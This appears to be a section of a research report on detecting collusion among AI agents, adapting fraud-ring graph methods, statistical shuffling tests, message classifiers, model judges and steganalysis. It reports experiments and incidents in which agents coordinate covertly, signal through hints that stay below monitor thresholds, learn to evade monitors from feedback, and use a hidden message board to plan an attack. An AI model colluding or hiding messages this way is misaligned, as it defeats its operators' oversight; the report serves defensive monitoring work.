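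## Finding groups that act together with the methods used against fraud rings

Most cartel screens compare two bidders at a time, but a coalition of agents can have hundreds of members, each with only a small part in the scheme. Online shops have the same problem with fake reviews, and social networks have it with bought followers. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) note that it is normal for a Twitter account to change its name, but a group of accounts taking turns using the same names is unlikely to be a coincidence.

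Fraud rings leave such patterns because accounts cost money. A seller of fake Facebook Likes needs thousands of Likes but controls few accounts, so the seller uses the same accounts to Like many customers' pages. Sellers also have deadlines and a limited number of machines, so their accounts tend to act at about the same time.

AI agents don't have these constraints, since an operator can start a thousand copies of one model in a minute. But agents that pass information to each other still have to use a shared resource, usually within the few hours that their runs overlap. Fraud detection methods should therefore suit agents that communicate this way. They are less promising for tacit collusion, in which the agents' only link may be that they can see each other's prices.

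### From a log to a graph

The usual starting point is a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of node and links only between different kinds. Here the two kinds are agents and the resources they use, such as files, web pages or pieces of work under review. Each action in the log becomes a link with a time and a type, such as a read or a write.

The graph's resource nodes should be as specific as the log allows. If every agent installs software from one package store and the graph has a single node for the store, all the agents appear connected. A message board hidden in the store, like the one OpenAI's agents used, becomes visible only when each stored item has its own node.

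In this invented log, three agents use four resources:

| Resource | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project notes | 10:02 | 10:04 | 15:30 |
| Cache item 17 | 10:20 | 10:21 | never |
| Cache item 42 | 11:05 | 11:09 | never |
| Test results | 11:40 | 13:10 | 11:43 |

An analyst can turn this into a graph of agents alone by linking any two that used the same resource. This links all three agents, so the analyst learns little from the links. The methods below differ mainly in how they determine which links matter.

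The analyst can also link resources rather than agents. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) describes studies that built networks of posts, hashtags or images and then traced suspicious clusters back to their authors. This suits agents that exist for only an hour, because the same file may appear in many batches even though each agent appears in only one.

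### Acting on the same things at the same time

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, define suspicious "lockstep" behavior on Facebook with three numbers. A group of at least n users and m pages is suspicious if every user in it Liked every page, and if for each page j there is a time t(j) such that

|t(j) − L(i, j)| ≤ Δt for every user i in the group,

where L(i, j) is the time at which user i Liked page j. Each page has its own window, so the group can Like one page in January and another in July and still match. In the table above, agents A and B match for n = 2, m = 3 and a window of ten minutes, because they used the notes and both cache items within a few minutes of each other. A looser version requires each user to match on only a fixed share of the pages.

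Finding every such group exactly would take far too long on a large graph, so CopyCatch starts from many randomly chosen Likes and repeatedly adjusts the windows and the set of pages to include more users, until no adjustment adds any.

Facebook used the method on billions of Likes. Staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found that all came from deceit, 13 through malicious browser extensions. When Beutel and colleagues planted fake attacks in artificial data, one run caught nearly all the attackers in large groups, but groups at the minimum size were hard to find.

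A successor called SynchroTrap handles actions that a user can repeat, such as logging in. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, count two actions as a match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other. The similarity of two users is

matched actions / (actions of the first + actions of the second − matched actions).

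With a limit of ten minutes, A and B have three matches among four actions each, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. A and C match only on the test results, so their similarity is 1 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 0.2. SynchroTrap links pairs of users whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set of users as a cluster. Two users who don't resemble each other can therefore be in the same cluster if a chain of similar users connects them.

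In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples from each of five applications and confirmed that at least 99 percent of the sampled accounts were malicious. Where Facebook could compare the results with its existing defences, those defences had missed at least 70 percent of the accounts.

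These figures measure precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. Recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed. Cao and colleagues discarded every cluster below 200 accounts, since almost all users in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. That cutoff would exclude a pair of reviewers that approve each other's work.

Fraud rings and colluding agents also differ in how much they must do to cause harm. With example limits of 20 users, five pages and one week, a group that has reached those limits can add fewer than 20 Likes a week to any further page without CopyCatch detecting it, which makes selling Likes unprofitable. Agents may need only one message containing a password or an answer, so a cap on their joint activity protects the operator much less.

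Honest agents also do the same thing at the same time more often than honest people do. A scheduler may start 500 copies of an agent at the same second, and all of them may open the same instructions first. Thresholds based on human speed will not work. According to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), one investigation treated accounts as linked if they retweeted a message within 10 seconds of its posting. People rarely react that fast, but software that responds to new posts automatically often does.

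### Unusually dense groups

Other methods ignore time and look for a set of users and objects that is much more densely linked than the rest of the graph. The best-known is FRAUDAR, from *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017). *Dupin* (2025) still lists FRAUDAR's score among five representative measures for fraud detection.

FRAUDAR scores a set S of users and objects by its average suspiciousness:

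g(S) = f(S) / |S|, where f(S) is the sum of the weights of all nodes in S and all links inside S.

The node weights can reflect outside evidence, such as an earlier alert, and are otherwise zero. A link to object j has weight 1 / log(d(j) + 5), where d(j) is the number of users linked to that object. Links to popular objects therefore count for less.

Suppose 1,000 agents all use the same ten standard tools, and ten of them also use ten files that no other agent opens. The last row shows a smaller group with its own files. The weighted scores use natural logarithms.

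| Set | Links | Links per node | FRAUDAR score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 agents and 10 standard tools | 10,000 | 9.9 | 1.43 |
| 10 agents and 10 private files | 100 | 5.0 | 1.85 |
| 5 agents and 5 private files | 25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

The ordinary tools look most suspicious when ranked by links per node, but the group of ten ranks first once the weights are applied. The group of five still scores below the ordinary tools, even though every member opened every file, so FRAUDAR would miss it unless the analyst removed those tools from the graph.

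FRAUDAR searches for the best set by starting with the whole graph and repeatedly removing the node whose removal reduces total suspiciousness least. It records the score at each step and returns the highest-scoring set. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set's score is at least half the highest possible.

They also prove that a group cannot lower its score by adding ordinary activity, which they call camouflage. A link's weight depends only on the popularity of the object, so the links inside the group keep their weight whatever else its members do. This matters for agents because they may spend most of their time on legitimate work.

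Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake users and 200 fake products among 2,000 of each in part of Amazon's review data. With or without camouflage, FRAUDAR identified the fake users with an F-measure (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.95 once at least 4 percent of the possible links between fake users and products existed.

On a 2009 copy of Twitter's follower graph with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts with 68 percent of all possible links between them. Raters who did not know which accounts came from the block classed 57 percent of a random sample of its followers and 40 percent of a random sample of its followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended. They classed 25 percent of a control group with similar follower counts and 12 percent of randomly chosen accounts the same way. The block contained more fraud than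 normal, but many of its accounts may have been honest. *EnsemFDet* (2019) criticises FRAUDAR for marking every node in a block as fraudulent and for being unable to determine the number of groups.

Density is also a poor guide when a large group meets in few places. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 customers, and the group's density was close to that of legitimate users. In the extreme case, 1,200 agents use a single message board. If the graph has one node for the board, it has 1,200 links among 1,201 nodes, or less than one per node. Giving each message its own node helps here too.

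### Networks of similar behavior

Investigators of political campaigns on social media often link accounts that behave alike, whether or not they acted at the same moment. Pacheco and colleagues describe a general procedure:

1. Choose a trace that independent users would rarely share, such as a sequence of hashtags, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Build the bipartite graph of accounts and traces, giving rare traces more weight.
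3. Calculate the similarity of each pair of accounts and keep only the strongest links.
4. Look for groups among the remaining links and inspect them by hand.

A common choice for the second step is TF-IDF, a weighting borrowed from text search. If account a uses trace r a total of c times, and n of N accounts use that trace at all, the weight is w(a, r) = c × log(N / n). The usual similarity is then the cosine,

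sim(a, b) = Σ w(a, r) w(b, r) / √(Σ w(a, r)² × Σ w(b, r)²),

which is 1 when two accounts have the same pattern and 0 when they share nothing. Suppose two agents out of 1,200 share a manual that 600 agents opened and a file that only the two of them opened. If each agent opened each item once, the file adds about 85 times as much to the top of the fraction as the manual does.

Pacheco and colleagues applied the procedure to five kinds of trace on Twitter. Using images from the Hong Kong protests, they found three clusters containing 315 of 2,945 accounts, some supporting the protests and some opposing them. They also linked accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through an app that tweeted at President Trump after gun deaths. These accounts were coordinated through a shared tool,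 and the graph does not show whether a campaign is open or deceptive. The share button on a news site can also lead strangers to post identical text.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combines five such networks, including ones for shared hashtags, URLs and images. It keeps only the strongest 0.001 percent of links among 49,333 accounts, which would be about 12,000 of the 1.2 billion possible pairs. A cut this strict reduces false alarms, but it always leaves some links, even if every account is honest. An operator that applied the same cut to its agents every day would have suspects every day, so it needs an estimate of what chance would produce to judge whether those links are meaningful.

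### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose 1,200 agents each use 20 of 10,000 resources, chosen at random and independently. There are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs of agents. The probability that a given pair shares exactly k resources is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(9,980, 20 − k) / C(10,000, 20),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives the number to expect in the whole log:

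| Resources shared | Probability for one pair | Expected pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0007 | about 500 |
| 3 | 0.0000076 | about 5 |
| 4 | 0.000000055 | about 0.04 |

In a log this size, about five pairs should share three resources by chance, even though the probability for any single pair is less than one in 100,000. Four shared resources would be more suspicious, because only about one log in 25 would contain such a pair by chance.

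The calculation fails when some resources are popular. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 resources are common documents and tools, and each agent draws ten of its 20 resources from these and ten from the other 9,900. The expected number of pairs that share exactly four resources then rises from 0.04 to about 5,800, even though the agents still choose independently.

Identical tasks have an even larger effect. Suppose the 1,200 agents work on 60 tasks, with 20 agents on each. Each task has its own 40 files, and every agent opens 20 of them. The 11,400 pairs of agents with the same task would then share an average of ten files per pair, and the threshold of four would flag practically all of these pairs.

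### Reshuffling within task and batch

A fairer chance model keeps the popularity of resources and the structure of tasks, and randomises only what coordination would change. Pacheco and colleagues suggest shuffling the bipartite graph for this purpose, although they had not yet tried it. For agents, the shuffle can work as follows:

1. Pick two log entries from the same task and batch, for example "A opened file 1" and "B opened file 2".
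2. Swap the agents, so that A opened file 2 and B opened file 1. Skip the swap if either agent had already opened its new file.
3. Repeat until the log is thoroughly mixed, then record the largest overlap between any two agents.
4. Do all of this 999 times, starting from the real log.

Each shuffle preserves how many files each agent opens and how many readers each file has in each task. If the largest overlap between any two agents is 18 files in the real log, and four of the 999 shuffled logs have a largest overlap of at least 18, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. Using the largest overlap from each shuffle also accounts for the number of pairs. Testing each pair separately would require a much stricter threshold, and millions of shuffles to estimate p-values that small.

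In the example with 60 tasks, an overlap of ten files is normal under this model. The expected number of pairs that share 18 or more of their 20 files by chance is only about 0.003, so one such pair would deserve attention. The same procedure works for a FRAUDAR score or the size of a lockstep group. If timing matters, the analyst should also restrict swaps to entries from the same part of a run. Otherwise the shuffle will remove the synchrony that the scheduler created, and honest agents will look suspicious by comparison.

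The actions of copies of one model will overlap more in the real log than in the shuffled logs even if the copies have no contact, so the operator also needs runs by isolated copies for comparison.

Shuffling within tasks can also hide collusion. If all 20 agents on a task read the same illicit notes, the shuffled logs will show the same overlap as the real ones. The method can therefore find a coalition of some of the agents on a task, but not one that includes all of them. To find a coalition that includes everyone, the operator can look for specific items shared by agents on unrelated tasks, since honest agents should rarely have such items in common. Searching for coalitions of any size takes far more comparisons than checking pairs, so it needs a stricter threshold.

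### Attempts on AI agents

The largest public test bed for these methods is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records 30 days of its activity as a graph with 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It defines a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes, much like CopyCatch with a single page. It counts 5,479 posts with such episodes, almost one in ten. On average, an episode involved about nine agents acting over four minutes.

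Posts with a coordinated episode received 506 percent more engagement in their first five days than other posts from the same community and period, and appeared 243 percent more often in copies of the site's feeds. The first figure is partly circular, because a post needs a burst of engagement to count as coordinated. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded accounts known to belong to the platform's own systems, the number of coordinated posts fell to 2,375 and the two increases fell to 365 and 105 percent. They also report an average of 4.15 agents for episodes on comments, even though an episode requires at least five, so the exact numbers warrant some caution.

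Nobody has established which of these episodes were collusion. Mukherjee and colleagues use the site's spam flags as rough labels but say they are not ground truth. An interesting post on a busy site could easily attract five agents in ten minutes without any coordination. When the researchers linked agents that took part in the same episodes, 97 percent of the agents formed one connected group. SynchroTrap's last step would therefore return nearly the whole site as a single cluster unless the analyst first removed most of the links.

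Agents on Moltbook can resemble each other for other innocent reasons. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopt the norms of the communities where they post. It is also unclear who is behind the accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes continuing debate about how many humans take part. In the data from Mukherjee and colleagues, the ten agents whose posts attract the most discussion are all linked to one X account, which could mean that they share an owner or that the records are wrong.

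*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies graphs to teams of agents that work for a user. The nodes are agents and tools, and the links are messages and tool calls. It builds one graph of the connections that the system's design allows and another of those that occur. A language model then judges whether the nodes, links and paths look abnormal. Comparing the two graphs is an easy way to find contact outside permitted teams. The evidence for the system is two case studies, one of an email assistant and one of Microsoft's Magentic-One. These can show that it catches chosen examples, but not how often it would flag honest teams.

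Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a detector for agents that belong to different companies, where a monitor sees only their outward behavior. It would combine statistics on wording, timing, tool calls and the link between agents' outputs and results. One component shuffles the agents' identities and calculates

z = (g − μ) / σ,

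where g is some measure of how agents and outcomes are paired in the real log, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation across the shuffled logs. This assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. If one bidder has lower costs, it will win more often than the shuffled logs predict without colluding, so the shuffle should only exchange agents with the same role, model and task.

The result tables include an AUROC of 0.99, but Ghanem labels every number in them an illustrative placeholder, so the tables are not evidence that the detector works.

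None of this work measures recall at a known false-alarm rate on real agent traffic. The strong results for CopyCatch and SynchroTrap come from networks of human users with hundreds of millions of accounts, where an operator can ignore small groups and still remove millions of fake actions. OpenAI's records from July 2026 would allow a more relevant test. Investigators know most of the agents that used the main board, so they could check how many of them each method finds among the tens of thousands of agents in the same evaluation.

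## Reading the messages for signs of a hidden agreement

Screens and graphs can show that agents behaved alike or were in contact, but the best evidence of why is often in their messages. People can't read the messages of thousands of agents, so programs have to do most of the reading. Programs that look only at words need little enough computing power to run on every message. A language model acting as a judge needs more, but it can follow an argument. The operator also has to decide how much of a conversation the monitor reads at once and how precisely to describe what it should look for.

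### Word classifiers and model judges

A word classifier learns from labelled examples which words are more common in collusive messages. Mohsin and Rahman trained one on single words and word pairs, and built another classifier on ModernBERT, a small language model. They compared both with two larger models that read a committee's public conversation and judged whether each agent was secretly coordinating. All four had to decide before the committee voted.

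| Monitor | Recall at 1 percent false alarms | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words and word pairs | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 0.25 | 0.67 |

No monitor caught more than a quarter of the attempts, partly because in 57 percent of them no colluder argued for the target in public. The judges needed no examples and did about as well as the classifiers, which had been trained on examples of collusion in the same kind of committee. An operator will rarely have such examples.

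When the judges read the conversation after the vote, their AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97, because they could see the result. A judge meant to find hidden agreements should therefore read only what agents wrote before the decision.

The accuracy of word classifiers also depends on how agents write. METR reproduces a request from the OpenAI message board that is one string of capitals and abbreviations joined by underscores. A classifier trained on ordinary prose would treat most of it as a single unknown word unless the operator split it first.

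A judge's answers depend heavily on the question. Nakamura and colleagues had their judge score collusion in general. Cahyono used a much narrower prompt to classify how collusion began in the review game, giving the judge the rule the agents were under and asking whether their messages established "a two-sided arrangement to submit accept verdicts". Another reader can check the answer against the messages, but the judge will miss any other kind of agreement.

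### Two agents looking for each other

In most collusion experiments, the colluders know who their partners are or have a private channel. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), they had neither advantage. In each trial, three, five or seven agents planned a payment system in the chat channel of an invented company. Two agents chosen at random were "schemers", whose prompt said that any number of the others, including none, might share their role. The schemers had to find each other in the channel while their colleagues and a monitor read every message. Each schemer could, only once, privately name a suspected partner or declare that there was none. A trial succeeded if the two named each other within 15 rounds.

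This is instructed collusion, since the prompt told the schemers to look for a partner. One version of the prompt also gave them general advice on signalling discreetly, and the other left the method to them. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with 30 trials for each combination. The last row shows how often two agents would succeed if each named a colleague at random.

| Agents' model | Advice on signalling | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
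| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70 | 43 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93 | 57 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90 | 83 | 60 |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43 | 13 | 3 |
| Random naming | | 25 | 6 | 3 |

Only Gemini agents found each other without advice. The private notes of the other agents suggest that Claude agents often kept quiet for fear of detection, while GPT-5.1 agents waited for the other schemer to reveal itself. Claude's results with advice show that its agents were able to find each other. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are weak evidence of what current agents would do.

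Some of the successes were probably luck. In a control with three agents and only one schemer, Gemini without advice correctly said it had no partner in just 14 of 30 trials. If the Gemini pairs that failed to recognise each other were guessing, about five of Gemini's 45 successes without advice would have been lucky. Those five would contain no signal for a monitor to detect, but they are too few to explain the results below.

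The ordinary agents were instructed to speak up about suspicious behaviour, but none accused a schemer in any trial. In one trial, one of them privately noted a possible warning sign, then dropped its suspicion when the work continued in the open.

### How many pairs the monitors caught

Kaushik and colleagues tested three monitor designs on the same transcripts. The first read one message at a time, with its sender's name, and had no memory of earlier messages. The second also read one message at a time but kept running notes. The third read the whole transcript after the trial. Each gave suspicion scores from 0 to 10. For the first two designs, an agent's score was the highest that any of its messages received.

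With three monitor models and four groups of agents (the three models with advice, and Gemini without it), this made 36 configurations. A monitor was counted as catching a successful pair if it flagged at least one of the two schemers. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, monitors caught fewer than half of the successful pairs in 31 of the 36 configurations. The other five involved Gemini agents with advice.

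The next table shows the percentage of successful pairs that monitors caught among Gemini agents without advice. The last column is for monitors that also received a description of how such agents tend to signal.

| Monitor model | What it read | Standard prompt | With description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single messages | 37.2 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Messages and its notes | 30.5 | 53.7 |
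| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole transcript | 21.8 | 26.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single messages | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Messages and its notes | 18.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole transcript | 38.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Single messages | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Messages and its notes | 28.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Whole transcript | 17.1 | 38.4 |

Recall with the standard prompt ranges from 17 to 45 percent, and even this overstates how useful the monitors would be, because recall is measured per pair and the false-alarm rate per agent. A monitor that flagged 5 percent of agents at random would catch about 10 percent of the pairs (1 − 0.95²). In a channel with seven honest agents, it would flag at least one of them about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). Real false alarms may cluster in particular conversations, which would lower this figure, but Kaushik and colleagues did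 not test the monitors on channels without schemers.

The scores were also too coarse for a precise threshold. Many agents had the same whole-number score, so the researchers flagged a random share of those tied just below the cutoff to reach a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 percent. Without this step, the monitors caught between 0 and 22 percent of individual schemers at the 5 percent threshold, and at most 12 percent at the 1 percent threshold.

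A large operator would need a much lower false-alarm rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, ten million honest trajectories would produce 500,000 false alerts.

Reading more of the conversation helped with some agents but not others. When Gemini agents had advice, the Gemini monitor caught 49 percent of pairs from single messages and 82 percent from whole transcripts. Without advice, it caught 37 percent from single messages and 22 percent from whole transcripts. Much of that drop could be chance, since there were only 45 successful pairs to catch. The prompts may also have contributed. The published prompts for monitors with notes or whole transcripts included a warning about a penalty for false suspicion,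 but the prompt for single messages did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more context from that of greater caution.

### Telling the monitor what to look for

The standard prompt already named some general warning signs. To test a more specific description, Kaushik and colleagues divided the trials into three parts. GPT-5.1 read two parts, including the schemers' private notes, and described the signalling strategies it found. For each strategy, it covered what a reader could observe, how a partner's response would differ from ordinary agreement, and what innocent behaviour looks similar. The monitors then used the description on the remaining part, and the researchers repeated this process until they had tested every trial.

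Recall rose in 32 of the 36 configurations, and in 18 of them the 95 percent interval for the change excluded zero. The description helped most reliably when the monitor could connect several messages. The interval excluded zero in 8 of 12 configurations with notes and 7 of 12 with whole transcripts, but only 3 of 12 with single messages. For Gemini agents without advice, recall was still only 27 to 54 percent.

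An operator is unlikely to have examples this close to what it is looking for. An earlier test was more realistic because it took the description from agents that had advice and applied it to agents that had none. The AUROC rose in three of six configurations and fell in the other three. One Gemini monitor's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.56, so a description that fits the wrong case can make a monitor less accurate. Operators should test any new description on old transcripts before relying on it.

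### Did the monitors miss the hints or hold back?

Kaushik and colleagues explain these results with a model that has two thresholds. Let E(m, S) be how strongly a message m suggests a joint plan to someone who knows the situation S. The partner joins in if E(m, S) is at least θ_C, and the monitor acts if it is at least θ_D. If θ_C is lower than θ_D, any message with

θ_C ≤ E(m, S) < θ_D

recruits the partner without provoking the monitor.

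A second experiment shows why the partner's threshold can be low. Two agents with 40 points each can pay 10 points to try to take money from a third player. If both try, each ends up with 80, while an agent that tries alone ends up with 30. If p is the probability that the other agent will try, joining pays when

80p + 30(1 − p) > 40, that is, when p > 0.2.

A monitor usually has more to lose from being wrong. If it considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed case, it should accuse only when p > 10(1 − p), which means p must be above about 0.91. Kaushik and colleagues call the gap between the thresholds the "Blackstone band", after the English jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

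In this experiment, one of the two agents sent the other a message first, and a monitor that read it could deduct up to 35 points from the sender. Hints in these messages influenced the partner. With the monitor present, 90 to 100 percent of partners joined in after the main hint. When the researchers removed all mention of a message, only 40 to 56 percent did.

The monitors usually understood the hints too. In their written reasons, Claude called the hint an attempt at collusion in 81 percent of cases, GPT-5.1 in 84 percent and Gemini in 99 percent. All three always imposed the full deduction for an open proposal. For hints, Claude did so in 3 percent of cases, Gemini in 46 percent and GPT-5.1 in 51 percent. In 74 percent of its decisions, Claude recognised the attempt but withheld the full deduction because the message was not explicit.

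This supports the two-threshold model, especially for Claude, but the reason for the restraint is unclear. The monitor faced no penalty for making deductions, so the setup did not discourage false accusations. The caution probably comes from the models' training. If so, an operator can partly overcome it by asking the monitor how likely collusion is rather than what punishment to impose, and by sending uncertain cases to a second reader.

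Lowering the threshold would help less in the work channel. If the monitors there had detected the schemers but scored them too low to be flagged, the schemers should still have scored higher than their colleagues, and the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would have been high. For Gemini agents without advice, it was between 0.52 and 0.70. In one such trial that Kaushik and colleagues reproduce in full, no whole-transcript monitor gave any agent more than 2 out of 10, and two of the three gave every agent 0. A monitor that gave a 0 in every doubtful case would also have a low AUROC, so caution may explain part of the result. But the monitors mostly seem to have been unable to tell schemers from colleagues, so a lower threshold would mainly add false alarms.

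The partner has an advantage over the monitor because it knows which of its own messages were meant as tests, while the monitor has to consider every message. No threshold accounts for this advantage. Kaushik and colleagues suggest modelling the relationships between agents and how evidence builds up between them, so a monitor could score pairs of agents rather than individual ones, though none of the three designs did this.

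Agents may also learn to evade a monitor from its feedback. Claude and Gemini agents became harder to catch over 50 rounds with feedback on each deduction, so operators should hide a monitor's scores from the agents being monitored.

### Agents that think a channel is private

Agents write much more openly when they don't expect anyone else to read their messages. Zeng and Rudzicz recorded 1,869 messages that pairs of agents exchanged through a secret channel in 31 games of Liar's Bar. In this card game, players can lie about which cards they put down, and only the next player may challenge what they claim. The researchers sorted the messages with regular expressions, which are search patterns for particular words and phrases.

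About 93 percent of the messages matched the patterns for proposing a strategy, and 90 percent matched those for affirming the alliance. Agents revealed their cards in 80 percent of messages, promised not to challenge their partner in 74 percent, and named an opponent to eliminate in 74 percent. Only 45 percent matched the patterns for secrecy, but every category appeared in all 31 games. A monitor that searched only for secrecy would therefore have found every game, though it would have missed more than half of the messages.

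The agents' behaviour matched their promises. The colluders' average challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent after the channel opened, and their score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. The promises may not have been necessary, though. Challenges also fell when the researchers gave a pair no channel, only a shared hint to spare each other, which would have left a monitor with no messages to read.

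Zeng and Rudzicz measured how often colluders use these phrases, but not how often honest teams do. Honest teams also propose strategies and call each other partners, so the two most common categories would probably cause many false alarms. A promise not to challenge is much more specific to collusion because the game depends on challenges. For reviewers, the equivalent would be a promise to approve work they haven't seen. The agents were also small models from 2024 or earlier, some of them confused enough to suggest eliminating themselves, and stronger models may collude less openly.

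Word searches are more reliable when the monitor counts matches across a conversation instead of reacting to a single one. Suppose a pattern independently matches each honest message with a probability of 1 percent. An honest conversation of 60 messages, about the average length in these games, then has a 45 percent chance of at least one match but only about a 0.04 percent chance of five or more. At the rate Zeng and Rudzicz found for secrecy, a colluding conversation of that length would have about 27 matches. Matches in honest conversations will cluster when a team discusses passwords or confidential data, so the operator should set the cutoff using its own honest conversations.

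Agents also wrote openly on OpenAI's message board. METR estimates that by the afternoon of July 11, about 60 percent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A random sample of five messages from that afternoon would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one about the attack.

### A procedure for reading the messages

The operator should start where agents are most likely to have written openly and where honest agents have the least reason to communicate:

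1. Read a few random messages from any channel that should not exist, such as notes in a shared store between runs that should be isolated.
2. Run word patterns over all permitted private channels, and read the conversations with the most matches.
3. For groups that a screen or graph has flagged, read what the members wrote before their behaviour changed or before the suspicious decision.
4. Give a model judge the public conversations, with a narrow question and only the messages that preceded the decision.

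The last step will probably find the least, and it will miss encoded messages, which need separate statistical tests. For every suspicious conversation, the reader should also check what the agents did next, since agents do not always carry out a plan to collude.

An operator who reads only the flagged conversations can count false alarms but can't estimate how much the monitor misses. That requires reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations too. Suppose the monitor flags 200 of 10,000 conversations, and human readers confirm 60. They then read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged conversations and find three collusive ones. That rate of 1 percent suggests about 98 missed cases, so estimated recall is 60 / (60 + 98), or 38 percent. The 95 percent interval for three out of 300 is about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so recall could be anywhere from 17 to 75 percent. Taking more of the sample from conversations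 just below the threshold will usually narrow this range, as long as the calculation weights each group correctly.

Human readers need checking too. At least two should label the same conversations independently, without seeing the judge's score or each other's labels. Simple agreement is misleading when collusion is rare. Suppose two readers each mark ten of 100 conversations as collusive and agree on 90 of the 100. They then agree on only five of the 15 conversations that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

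κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the readers agree this poorly, their labels are a weak test of any judge, and the operator should first make the question more precise.

The same calculation can then compare the judge with the readers. Checking which categories the judge confuses also helps. METR's classifier of board messages was especially unreliable at separating attempts to trick the grader from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories.

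A few simple checks can catch some of a model's classification errors before a person reads anything. When Kaushik and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify the written reasons in their game, they required an exact quotation to support each positive answer. A program rejected any answer whose quotation was not in the text, which removed between 1 and 3 percent of positives. They also gave the model cases in which the answer should be no, such as looking for doubts about an open proposal. When they repeated the classification on 100 texts, 97 percent of the answers were the same. This shows that the model is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

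Operators can also compare a monitor's flags with reports from staff. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found further incidents. This suggests that the monitor catches conduct people notice, but it does not measure recall for agreements that are hard to see. Human labels have the same limit. Three people who read trials from the work channel found much the same signalling strategies as GPT-5.1, but they knew who the schemers were and could see their private notes. Nobody has measured how many pairs of schemers a person would find from the public messages alone. To test a judge on cases that human readers may also miss, the operator needs runs in which it already knows which agents colluded.

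## Testing for messages hidden inside ordinary text

Simmons (1984) imagined two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that the warden reads. The warden stops any letter that looks suspicious, so the prisoners have to hide that they are planning anything. Agents whose operator reads their messages are in the same position. Even a careful judge will miss an agreement if the words seem to be about something else.

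Steganography is hiding a message inside innocent-looking content, and steganalysis is testing content for hidden messages. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) points out that a tester may detect a hidden message without being able to recover it. Detection alone can be enough to justify an investigation by an operator.

### The limit on every detector

Cachin (1998) measured how well a message is hidden by comparing two probability distributions. Let P(x) be the chance that an honest agent writes the text x, and Q(x) the chance that an agent with something to hide writes it. The relative entropy between them is

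D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The relative entropy D is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose honest agents end a status report with "done" or "finished" equally often, while colluding agents write "done" 71 percent of the time and "finished" 29 percent. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.71) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.29), or about 0.1 nats per report.

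Relative entropy limits every detector that works from the text, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a monitor reads n independent messages from each agent and flags a share α of honest agents and a larger share β of colluding ones, then

α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)) ≤ nD.

With α = 0.01 and D = 0.1, the largest possible β is about 0.13 for a single message. For ten messages, nD is 1 and the largest possible β is about 0.65. Ghanem uses a simpler formula, β ≤ α + √(nD/2), which gives looser limits of about 0.23 and 0.72.

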